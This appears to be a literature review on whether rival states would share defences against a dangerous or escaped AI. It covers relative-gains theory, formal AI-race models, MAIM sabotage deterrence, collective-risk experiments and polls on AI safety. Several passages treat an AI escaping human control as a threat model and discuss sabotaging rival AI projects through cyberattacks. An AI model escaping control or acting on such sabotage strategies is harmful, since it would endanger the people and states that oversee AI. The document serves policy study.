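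Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged the many-actor result on different grounds. He argued that states compare percentage gains, and that new states now form when existing ones break up, as the Soviet Union did. He found that, under these assumptions, relative gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions even as the number of states rises.

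The point about percentages matters for sharing between a leader and a follower. If A has a capability of 100 and B has 50, and each gains 10, A's lead is still 50. But B has grown by 20 per cent and A by 10, so A has gone from twice B's strength to about 1.8 times. Equal shares therefore reduce the leader's proportional advantage, and the state with the better AI has a reason to object even to a bargain that looks fair. Mosher's other assumption matters less for an escaped AI, which adds a competitor without breaking up existing ones.

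Another objection concerns public goods, which benefit everyone, including those who did not pay for them. According to the summary of a research project on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, Snidal's conclusions fail for such goods when there are many actors. The summary is not a proof, but the result does reverse in a simple case. Suppose A and B each spend 1 to rid the internet of a dangerous AI, and every state, including A and B, benefits by 3. A and B each end up with 2 and the bystanders with 3. With only two states, neither falls behind. With three states, A and B are each 0.5 behind the average of the others, and with five they are 0.75 behind. These are the figures from the many-actor result with the sign changed.

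So it matters a good deal whether the benefits of a defence stay with those who share it. A private exchange of threat reports resembles the deal in which outsiders get nothing. Removing the AI altogether resembles the public good, where a state that cared about its standing would want others to do the work. Even so, A would gain 2 in absolute terms, and would refuse only if it were highly sensitive to gaps.

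### Trade between enemies

Evidence on whether states behave like this comes mostly from trade, which gives both partners resources they could spend on arms. *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman, 1996) studied Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and America's trade with Japan before the Second. Liberman concluded that relative economic gains were not very important in either case, although these are cases where one would most expect fear of a partner's gains to restrain trade.

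He attributed this largely to multipolarity, meaning that there are several great powers rather than two. When there are several, alliances shift so easily that a state can rarely make itself safer by trading less with one rival. He also noted that cutting trade can make a rival more hostile. He criticised earlier studies for not separating policies that states adopted for their security from policies they adopted to get richer. The same ambiguity weakens Grieco's evidence from the Tokyo Round.

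Both pairs of countries later fought each other, so the cases show how governments behaved but don't show that they were right. The cases also fit Snidal's model of many actors better than they fit a contest between two leading AI powers. If two states are far ahead of the rest, their governments will be less reassured by shifting alliances than the governments Liberman studied were.

Even war does not reliably stop trade between enemies. Barbieri and Levy's *Sleeping with the Enemy* (1999) compared trade before, during and after wars for seven pairs of states since 1870. In most cases, war had no significant effect on the trading relationship, although it sometimes caused a temporary decline. A simple theory of relative gains would predict that at least one side stops trading.

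Grinberg's *Trade in War* (2025) offers an explanation that bears directly on dual-use defences. Governments decide product by product whether to trade, and consider how long the enemy would take to turn each product into military strength. Placing the order, transporting the goods, manufacturing something from them and collecting taxes on the result all take time. A gun is useful at once, whereas raw gemstones have to be made into jewellery and exported, and the earnings taxed, before the revenue can buy weapons. If the war will be over before that happens, the trade is harmless. Governments also consider how much revenue they would lose by stopping, and continue trade that their own economy cannot do without.

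| | The enemy converts it quickly | The enemy converts it slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping would cost the state a lot** | Trade continues, to protect long-term security | Trade continues, for both reasons |
| **Stopping would cost the state little** | Trade stops | Trade continues, because the enemy cannot use the gains in time |

A list of unrepaired software flaws has almost no conversion time, and neither does a model that can find them. On Grinberg's account both fall in the same category as guns, and a state would withhold them unless doing so caused it great harm. A common AI threat might make withholding them that harmful, which would move them from the bottom left of the table to the top left. The generally permissive record of trade between enemies is therefore weak evidence that rivals would share such lists or models, because most of what enemies traded was harder to use as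 a weapon.

Two other parts of the theory change when the danger comes from a third party. Grinberg expects a state fighting for survival to trade less with its enemy, because the enemy is the threat. If an AI is the threat, higher stakes are a reason to share more with a rival, provided the government believes the AI is the greater danger. The slow conversion of gains into military power is also less reassuring. A belligerent can discount gains that reach its enemy after the war, partly because the winner can impose terms on the loser. Defeating an AI would not settle the rivalry between A and B, so A has to worry about what B will do with the defence years later.

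However, stockpiles can make cooperation easier. Grinberg points out that an army with a month's supply of gunpowder gains nothing immediate from another month's worth. Similarly, if B already has a model as good as A's, a copy of A's gives it little new power. Rivals who are nearly equal may therefore find it easier to exchange defences than a leader and a follower would, although they are also the pair for whom a small lead might be decisive.

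*Trading with the Enemy* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) lets states choose how much to arm, whereas the example based on Powell holds arming fixed. In its model, trade between adversaries with similar resources leads both to arm less, because arming alters the prices at which they trade. If their resources differ enough, one of them may arm more, and trade may leave it no better off. Sharing an AI model or a list of flaws involves no such market price, so it may not lead rivals with similar resources to arm less.

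### Where a dual-use defence breaks the assumptions

These models either predate any serious prospect of an escaped AI or don't address it. Researchers have since built others for AI races. The older models still help show which features of a defence matter, because a powerful defence breaks some of their assumptions.

Repeated play works as a safeguard only if there is a next round. Miller points out that the Prisoner's Dilemma no longer describes the situation once either player can destroy the other. Suppose that cheating permanently disables the victim with probability q, and that a state with no rival left gets 3 a round. With the original payoffs and no concern for gaps, A then needs a d of at least 1/(2 − q) to cooperate. This threshold is 0.5 when cheating never disables the victim, 0.67 when it does so half the time, and 1 when it always does. A defence that could also cripple a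 rival would thus discourage cooperation much as a very high r does, even between states that cared only about their own payoffs.

Repeated play also requires that A can stop cooperating if B cheats. A can withhold the next monthly incident report, but it can't take back a copy of a model. It can only threaten to withhold later versions, which deters B less if the first version was good enough. If A kept the model on its own machines and let B submit code for the model to check, A could cut B off at any time. But B would have to show A its code, and B might fear that more than it fears the AI.

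The cost of force is harder to judge. Between states with nuclear weapons, a full-scale war would cost far more than anything in the table, so by Powell's reasoning they should be able to tolerate large gaps. That would change if a shared tool could disable the networks that control a rival's missiles, because the victim could no longer impose that cost on an attacker. Attacks short of war are a problem even if the missiles are safe. B might use A's model to steal secrets or interrupt a power supply, expecting that A would not start a nuclear war over it. The cost of that kind of force is already low, and a better model would probably lower it further.

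## Formal models of sharing safety knowledge in an AI race

The models of relative gains take the danger as given. In an AI race, however, the rivals are building the systems that might escape, and each decides how careful to be. Models of such races usually assume that safety measures slow development and that an accident harms everyone, whoever causes it. State A then has two reasons to hesitate before sharing a safety method with State B: B might gain more from it, and B might take bigger risks once it felt safer.

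### Speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model that later authors have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

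A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity resembles the sensitivity to relative gains in Grieco's formula, except that it measures how bad it is to come second, whatever the size of the gap.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 1.5, enmity (e) is 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, a little, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance at s = µ/(2e), which is 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. The formulas for better-informed teams give higher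 risks.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enmity of 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **Enmity of 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |

The race is safest when teams don't know their capabilities, because no team can tell whether cutting corners would be worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate. When both teams' capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, e. If e is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

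This matters for sharing because an incident report or a new training technique may reveal the sender's progress to a rival. In these examples, though, learning the rival's capability changes the risk by only two or three percentage points, while halving enmity lowers it by at least 17. Armstrong and colleagues suggest shared discoveries and joint projects as ways to reduce enmity, so an exchange that gave away some secrets could still be worthwhile.

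Their result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) kept the payoffs and the trade-off between safety and speed but added luck. Two states compete, and performing better raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. The size of the increase depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6 and 88 per cent if it is 20.

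More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small sacrifice of safety brings a larger increase in the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race safer. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut corners on safety if they learn that they are close. The first effect is stronger when decisiveness is low, meaning that luck matters a good deal. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that.

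Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race for intercontinental missiles as an example of the harm secrecy can do. By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly in response. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that the model is right.

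Another of their results is more relevant to an AI that escapes, because the second-place developer could also release one. When the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, each chooses 55 per cent as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered.

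In both models, a state can be safer only by going slower. A shared safety method might make the same system less dangerous without slowing the state down, but even that may not reduce the overall risk.

### How a safety method can raise the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be first to make a powerful technology work. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up each period. It can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state at level 2 can also deploy a weaker version it understands better, which is less likely to win but also less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if either causes a disaster.

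In the paper's charted example, state A starts at level 2 and state B at level 1, and each has a 25 per cent chance of moving up a level in any period. Suppose that a state runs a 25 per cent risk of disaster each time it deploys the most powerful version of its AI, and that a new method would cut this risk to 15 per cent for both states. The remaining figures follow from the paper's parameters.

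| Enmity | Risk of the most powerful version | What the states do | Total risk of disaster | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | Deploy it at once | 26.7% | −0.28 | −0.70 |
| 0.6 | 15% | Deploy it at once | 16.0% | −0.17 | −0.65 |
| 0.3 | 25% | Wait, and deploy the weaker version if B catches up | 3.7% | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| 0.3 | 15% | Deploy it at once | 16.0% | −0.17 | −0.41 |

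At an enmity of 0.6, both states deploy their most powerful version with or without the method. A goes first because its version is better. With the method, A's attempt ends in disaster 15 per cent of the time and in victory 80 per cent of the time. In the remaining 5 per cent nothing happens and B gets a turn, which brings the total risk of disaster to 16 per cent. Sharing the method lowers that risk by more than 10 percentage points. Both states gain, but A gains about twice as much because it is more likely to win.

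At an enmity of 0.3 and without the method, neither state thinks the powerful version is worth the risk, so both wait. There is a 43 per cent chance that B catches up before A masters the technology, in which case both deploy the weaker version and the risk from then on is 8.7 per cent. The total risk is therefore 3.7 per cent (43 per cent of 8.7 per cent). With the method, the powerful version becomes safe enough that neither state waits, so the risk rises to 16 per cent and both are worse off than if nobody had invented the method.

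Economists call this risk compensation. People take more risks when an action becomes safer. A better method would not necessarily solve the problem. If it cut the risk of the powerful version almost to 5 per cent, which is the risk of the weaker version, the total risk at an enmity of 0.3 would still be above 5 per cent. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until these would reduce the risk substantially, or work on making the weaker version safer so that states choose it instead.

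This gives state A a reason to withhold a safety method, apart from any concern that B would gain more from it. Sharing a partial improvement is most likely to help between bitter rivals, but they are probably the least willing to share.

The increase in risk depends on the states having a safer option, such as waiting. If a dangerous AI is already loose, A and B are no longer choosing whether to create it, so a method for containing it is less likely to make them reckless. The danger of risk compensation is therefore greater for alignment techniques that help a state deploy its own next system than for repairs to hospital networks. In the example, both states also get the method at once, as they would if it were published. The calculation would be somewhat different for a state that already had the method and was deciding whether to share it.

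*Safety Not Guaranteed* also shows that, surprisingly, a race can become safer when the laggard catches up. If enmity is high and B's inferior technology works fairly well, B may gamble on deploying it before A wins. Catching up would let B get the same performance with less risk, so a close race would be safer than an unequal one. If enmity is moderate or B is too weak to have much chance, B holds back while it is behind, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a laboratory race also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind.

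### When a leader gains by sharing

None of this explains why a leader would choose to share. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) offers one explanation. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

In one model, a leader and a laggard accumulate knowledge of AI. In each period, each decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both. At some point that nobody knows in advance, a discovery produces "transformative AI". In every later period, whoever got there first benefits and the other loses. The leader can also give the laggard any part of its lead.

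A leader loses by sharing a discovery if it gets nothing in return. In the main example, a discovery is worth 0.9 a period to a state that has it alone and 0.45 to each state if both have it, so sharing transfers 0.45 a period from the leader to its rival. But the leader can offer to share if the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it then hands over an older one, which keeps the gap constant. Under this deal, the leader no longer has to fear that the laggard will cause an accident or win the race. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

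In this example, the leader and the laggard agree to the bargain only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard would rather race. If it is three or more ahead, the leader is confident enough of winning that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

Higher stakes can make the leader more willing to share safety knowledge, whereas on Grieco's account they should make sharing harder. In the example, losing the race carries a penalty of 4 per period. If the penalty were only 1, the leader would not share at any gap. The leader shares to protect its own security, because sharing keeps the laggard out of the race.

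Paying the laggard not to do research sometimes works as well as sharing knowledge. But the gap keeps growing while the leader pays, and once the laggard is too far behind to threaten anyone, the leader would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the money at the start. Sharing knowledge makes the laggard a stronger rival, which a realist would normally consider a drawback. In this model, though, it also keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

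Stafford and Trager also found that, for some parameter values, a bargain can survive when the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, or when the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. Their conclusion depends more on the assumption that the laggard can profit from the shared knowledge or use it to resume the race, but cannot use it to attack the leader. An AI model that finds flaws in software would break that assumption.

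*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists three main objections to the comparison with nuclear technology: there is no agreement about the risks of advanced AI, AI is intangible software, and the IAEA has failed. Intangibility seems the most serious objection for this bargain, because a laggard can copy and conceal software more easily than a reactor.

### Pacing and stopping

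In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing capabilities development so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies interested only in profit would slow down without government intervention. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

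Two companies each choose a development speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed g. Disaster becomes possible only once the more advanced company passes the threshold, and it would end both companies' profits. Each company's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's.

In the simplest case, disasters occur at a constant rate λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and permanent restraint is not. If λ is above (1 − g)α, the reverse is true. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects of the other.

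Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and λ is 0.3. If the threshold rises at half the maximum speed of development (g = 0.5), the two limits are 0.5 and 1, so the companies race. If better safety research raises g to 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and restraint becomes stable. This looks like the opposite of risk compensation. Companies that stay at the threshold can now advance almost as fast as companies that race, so they give up little by being careful.

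In the same model, a safety method can also lead the companies to race again. This happens if g stays at 0.9 and the method cuts λ from 0.3 to 0.05, because going beyond the threshold becomes less deadly. Rivals therefore have more to gain from sharing methods that let both advance safely than from sharing those that only make recklessness less deadly, though in practice one technique might do both.

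Both companies have the same threshold in the model, which in effect assumes that they already share their safety research. The model doesn't cover what happens if each keeps its safety methods secret, but it does cover secret capabilities. If companies develop AI models internally and rivals see them only on release, a longer delay before release makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. But if λ is high enough, restraint can be sustained whatever the delay.

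Openness has less straightforward effects in an earlier model by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The model assumes that a company cannot resume development after stopping, and that each company may suspect its rival will never stop. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. Detecting a rival's stop faster can then make an early stop less likely, because each company would rather wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

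In the older model, by Armstrong and colleagues, secrecy is safer in some races partly because teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. When rivals can respond, information about each other also lets them reward restraint. The model therefore does not show that rivals should hide their progress.

### An aligned superintelligence

The most extreme dual-use defence would be an aligned superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. It might protect everyone against misaligned systems, but it might also let its owner dominate every other state. In the bargain that Stafford and Trager describe, the leader shares every kind of discovery except the last, so even a cooperative leader ends up as the only state with transformative AI. The laggard in their model can only accept this or race, though a real laggard could also attack.

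The payoffs from *Safety Not Guaranteed* help show why alignment alone would not reassure a rival. Suppose the rival, B, thinks A's project will cause a disaster with probability p, giving B a loss of 1, and will otherwise leave A dominant, giving B a loss of e. B's expected loss is p + (1 − p)e, which is 0.92 if p is 0.2 and e is 0.9. If A proves that a new method has cut p to 0.05, B still expects to lose about 0.91, so it would be almost as willing as before to sabotage the project. If A could also persuade B that it would share power, so that e fell to 0.2, the expected loss would be only 0.24. But B could not enforce such a promise, especially against the owner of a superintelligence.

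In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project by covert cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centres. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Because they consider such sabotage relatively easy, they think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

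If this deterrence worked, it could make sharing easier, since a small lead would matter less if nobody could turn it into dominance. There are several reasons to doubt that it would work that well. B has to notice the project in time, but a developer may keep its best models internal. B also has to tell a bid for dominance from a large defensive project. A might retaliate against a strike on its data centres, which could lead to a war that neither wanted. And if sabotage is as easy as the argument requires, Powell's result on the use of force suggests that the rivals will find unequal gains harder to tolerate. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has set out changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites his article among different views on the subject.

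MAIM deterrence also conflicts with sharing cyber defences, even purely protective ones. If A gave B a model that repairs software flaws, B could use it to protect its data centres, and A would be less able to disable a dangerous project there.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states should not race at all. They adopt the assumptions used to justify a race, which are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. On those assumptions, they argue, a race would increase the risk of war between great powers, because a rival facing a decisive disadvantage would have strong reason to prevent it. They argue that a race would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy. They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, much like Jervis's Stag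 Hunt, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that the case for racing faces severe difficulties even if one accepts much of its advocates' worldview.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model that counts against this. When the winner gains a large enough advantage, the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. The intuition is that a state that expects its rival to race also expects to suffer the catastrophe whatever it does, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. Katzke and Futerman could answer that an agreement would change this expectation, but the agreement would have to be credible, and a state that puts survival first may not want to rely on it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful and argue that self-interest could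 lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Progress in safety might also weaken the case for restraint. The dilemma is about trust only while the danger of losing control outweighs the prize. In the repeated game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a state with an r of 0.5 was not tempted to cheat once the common danger exceeded 4. If shared alignment research reduced that danger from 6 to 3, the state would be tempted again, because each state would have a better chance of winning a superintelligence it could control.

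## Experiments and surveys on relative gains and shared threats

The formal models predict what rivals would do, given how sensitive they are to gaps between them and how much danger they face. Laboratory experimenters can set the danger themselves, give some players more than others and count how many groups cooperate. Pollsters can ask people whether they would accept falling behind a rival for the sake of safety.

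### Paying to avoid a shared disaster

Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, designed a game that many later experimenters have copied. Six students start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds they can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps whatever they have left. If it falls short, they risk losing what they have left, and they know the probability of that loss from the start. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

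| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Average result of paying nothing and failing | Result if all pay an equal share and succeed | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The groups at 10 per cent made a sensible choice, since a player who kept everything could expect €36. At 90 per cent, success was worth five times as much as failure, and half the groups still failed. The game resembles the Stag Hunt that Jervis used. Everyone does well if the group reaches the target, but a player who expects the others to fall short does better by paying nothing.

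These students had no quarrel with each other, and nobody could use the money in the fund against them. Their failures therefore give a rough baseline, showing that a grave danger does not guarantee cooperation even between people who have no reason to fear each other's gains.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* found that fear of crossing a dangerous threshold made cooperation to avoid it virtually assured when players knew where the threshold was, even if they did not know how much damage crossing it would do. When they did not know where it was, cooperation collapsed. This is discouraging for AI, because nobody can say how capable a system must be before it can escape human control, or how many networks states A and B would have to repair to contain one. Once an AI had escaped, some targets might become clearer, such as shutting down the data centres where it was running.

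### Unequal partners

Milinski's players all began with the same amount and could not talk to each other. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, changed both conditions. They recruited 240 students in Magdeburg and set the risk of loss at 50 per cent. A computer made the payments for the first three rounds. In the equal version, it paid €2 a round for each player. In the unequal version, it paid €4 a round for each of three "poor" players and nothing for three "rich" ones, which left the poor with €28 each and the rich with €40. In half the groups, players could twice announce how much they meant to pay, but the announcements were not binding.

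| | Equal wealth | Unequal wealth |
|---|---|---|
| **No announcements** | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| **Announcements** | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups in each version, luck could explain some of these differences. If inequality made no difference, a drop from five successes to two would happen about one time in six. The rise from two to six when players could make announcements is somewhat firmer evidence, since it would happen by luck about one time in twelve.

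The poor players' position is close to the one Grieco had in mind. If everyone paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, a rich player would finish with €26, compared with an average of €20 from gambling. A poor player would finish with €14, the same as the average from gambling. In Grieco's formula, V is 0 and W is 6, so the poor player's utility is −6k. A poor player who ignores gaps has no reason to prefer either course, and one who minds them even slightly will refuse to pay. But refusal is weak evidence that people mind gaps, because the poor gain nothing from this division anyway.

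Other divisions would have helped everyone. If each rich player had paid €16 and each poor player €12, the rich would have gained €4 and the poor €2. The successful groups went further and eliminated the initial inequality, with rich and poor players each paying about €20 over the whole game. In the groups that failed, the rich paid €12.83 on average and the poor €18.17.

Rich players in successful groups also contributed more early on. In the first round in which they had a choice, they paid €3.17 on average, compared with €2.06 for rich players in failing groups. When Tavoni and colleagues asked whether the rich should pay more, 90 per cent of poor players agreed, but only 62 per cent of rich players did.

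If a state with better models is like a rich player, an early and visible contribution might persuade its rival to contribute too. But a state that lends its rival a flaw-finding model gives up part of its lead and also gives the rival a weapon. The comparison fails there, because the poor player cannot use the rich player's money to attack anyone.

Poorer players sometimes make up for what richer ones fail to contribute. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated Milinski's game at a 90 per cent risk, with starting sums from €20 to €60. Poorer players carried a disproportionate share of the cost. This fits the calculation from Grieco's formula in which a larger danger raised the k at which a state would refuse an unequal bargain. It is also a warning that a frightened partner may accept terms it would otherwise think unfair.

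Communication seems to help in other settings too. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could express their mood and expectations did better, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication mainly helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind, and it made no difference to determined free riders.

### Allies who may fight later

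Unlike climate games, which have a disaster but no enemy, *Brothers in Arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) studied allies in a contest against an outsider. In some versions, allies who won would then have to fight each other for the prize. Allies put in far more effort than theory predicts for purely selfish players, and the prospect of a later fight did little to discourage them. But their solidarity often vanished as soon as the enemy was gone.

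In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (2015), the same three economists let victorious allies choose between sharing the prize peacefully and fighting over it. They were more likely to fight if the peaceful division was unequal. Allies who expected such a fight also did worse against the outside enemy, so an unequal division weakened the common defence even before the allies turned on each other. Allies could declare beforehand that they would not attack each other, but this did not make peace more likely. B's promise not to attack was worthless for much the same reason in the example based on Powell's model.

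People who can harm a rival group while helping their own often choose only to help. In *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) put players into two groups. Players could pay to benefit their own group, or pay the same amount to benefit it equally and also take money from the other group. A player with any k above zero should have chosen the second option, but most of the money that players gave went to helping without harming. The groups had no history, though, and little to fear from each other.

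No experiment appears to let players use the resources of a joint defence against their partners. In the contests run by Ke and colleagues, the resources that allies use against the enemy are gone before the allies fight each other, whereas a dual-use defence would still be available for that second fight.

Experimenters could add this feature to Milinski's game by letting each player, after the group reaches its target, use the fund to take half of what one other player has left. They could compare success rates with and without this stage, keeping the risk of loss for groups that miss the target at 90 per cent. If the added stage sharply reduced success rates, that would show that fear of partners is a serious obstacle even for people facing near-certain loss. Little change would support Lieshout's view that a severe enough danger overrides suspicion.

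### Whether people mind a partner's gain

In *Motivations for Choice*, the political scientist David Rousseau (2002) tested whether individuals base their choices on relative gains. Whether they did depended on their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Many followed other rules, such as equality or the largest joint gain. Some switched between rules, considering relative gains when they could win something and absolute gains when they could lose something.

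This mixed rule matters here because a joint defence against AI is mainly a way to avoid a loss. People who follow the rule would worry less about a partner's share in an emergency than in a trade deal. But people can also see the same defence as a gain. An official who sees a shared model as protection for hospitals might accept unequal terms, while a colleague who sees it as a step towards leadership in AI might refuse them.

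Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, ran a larger test on trade. They surveyed 3,170 Americans about their general attitudes in October 2013, and 2,350 of them took part in an experiment that December. Each participant read about a trade policy and rated it on a four-point scale. In one version, the United States gained jobs and its trading partner lost them. In another, the trading partner gained jobs and the United States lost them. In the third, both countries gained jobs.

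Respondents cared a great deal about American jobs. When a policy cost one American job and created 1,000 jobs abroad, 78 per cent opposed it. But on average they did not mind the partner gaining jobs too. When the United States gained jobs, average support was 2.78 if the partner also gained them and 2.74 if it lost them. An analyst looking only at these averages would put k close to zero.

The average combines groups with opposite preferences. People who scored low on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone favours hierarchy between groups, preferred the policy that helped both countries, while people who scored high preferred the one that hurt the partner. The half of the sample who had said in October that trade helps one country at the other's expense also preferred the policy that hurt the partner. Republicans were keener on that policy than Democrats were, and Democrats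 were keener on the one that helped both.

Mutz and Kim also found that respondents thought the United States gained less when its partner gained too, although the stated American gain was the same. A government that shared a defence with a rival might therefore have trouble convincing voters that they had benefited.

Their experiment does not cover the case that worried Grieco most, in which both sides gain but the partner gains more. It also concerns an unnamed trading partner rather than a feared rival. Still, it suggests that concern about relative gains depends largely on whether people believe a field is zero-sum. In May 2026 American Compass (2026), a think tank, asked 1,000 Americans about Chinese companies. Seventy per cent, including 76 per cent of Republicans and 64 per cent of Democrats, chose the view that the ruling party controls private firms as well as the armed forces, so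 helping the firms can also strengthen the armed forces. This view is close to a belief in high convertibility.

### What Americans want from the AI race

Polls from 2025 and 2026 show wide support both for leading in AI and for making it safe, and the balance between the two depends on the question asked. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked a national sample to choose between safety and speed.

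Two other polls asked respondents to weigh safety against America's position. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September 2026.

| Poll | What respondents had to judge | Result |
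|---|---|---|
| RAND | How important it is, from 0 to 10, for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI | 72% gave at least 6, and 37% gave 10 |
| Pew Research Center | How important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Gallup | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if capabilities develop more slowly, or to go as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for keeping the rules, 9% for speed |
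| Swartz | Whether to have stricter rules even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind in order to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split, although 63% saw a real possibility of that outcome |

Support for safety looks strongest when the only stated downside is delay and weaker when it is falling behind, though the polls differ too much in date, sample and wording for a firm comparison. Many people also want both safety and competitiveness. In a March 2025 Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, majorities wanted stricter rules at home and also wanted to slow China's progress.

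*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC that asked separately about keeping AI under human control and competing with China. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

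Sponsors may bias some of the results. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted slow and heavily regulated development. A coalition of artists paid for the survey that Jones (2026) described in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. The Associated Press poll had no campaign behind it, and its results point in the same direction, so it is harder to attribute these findings to sponsorship alone.

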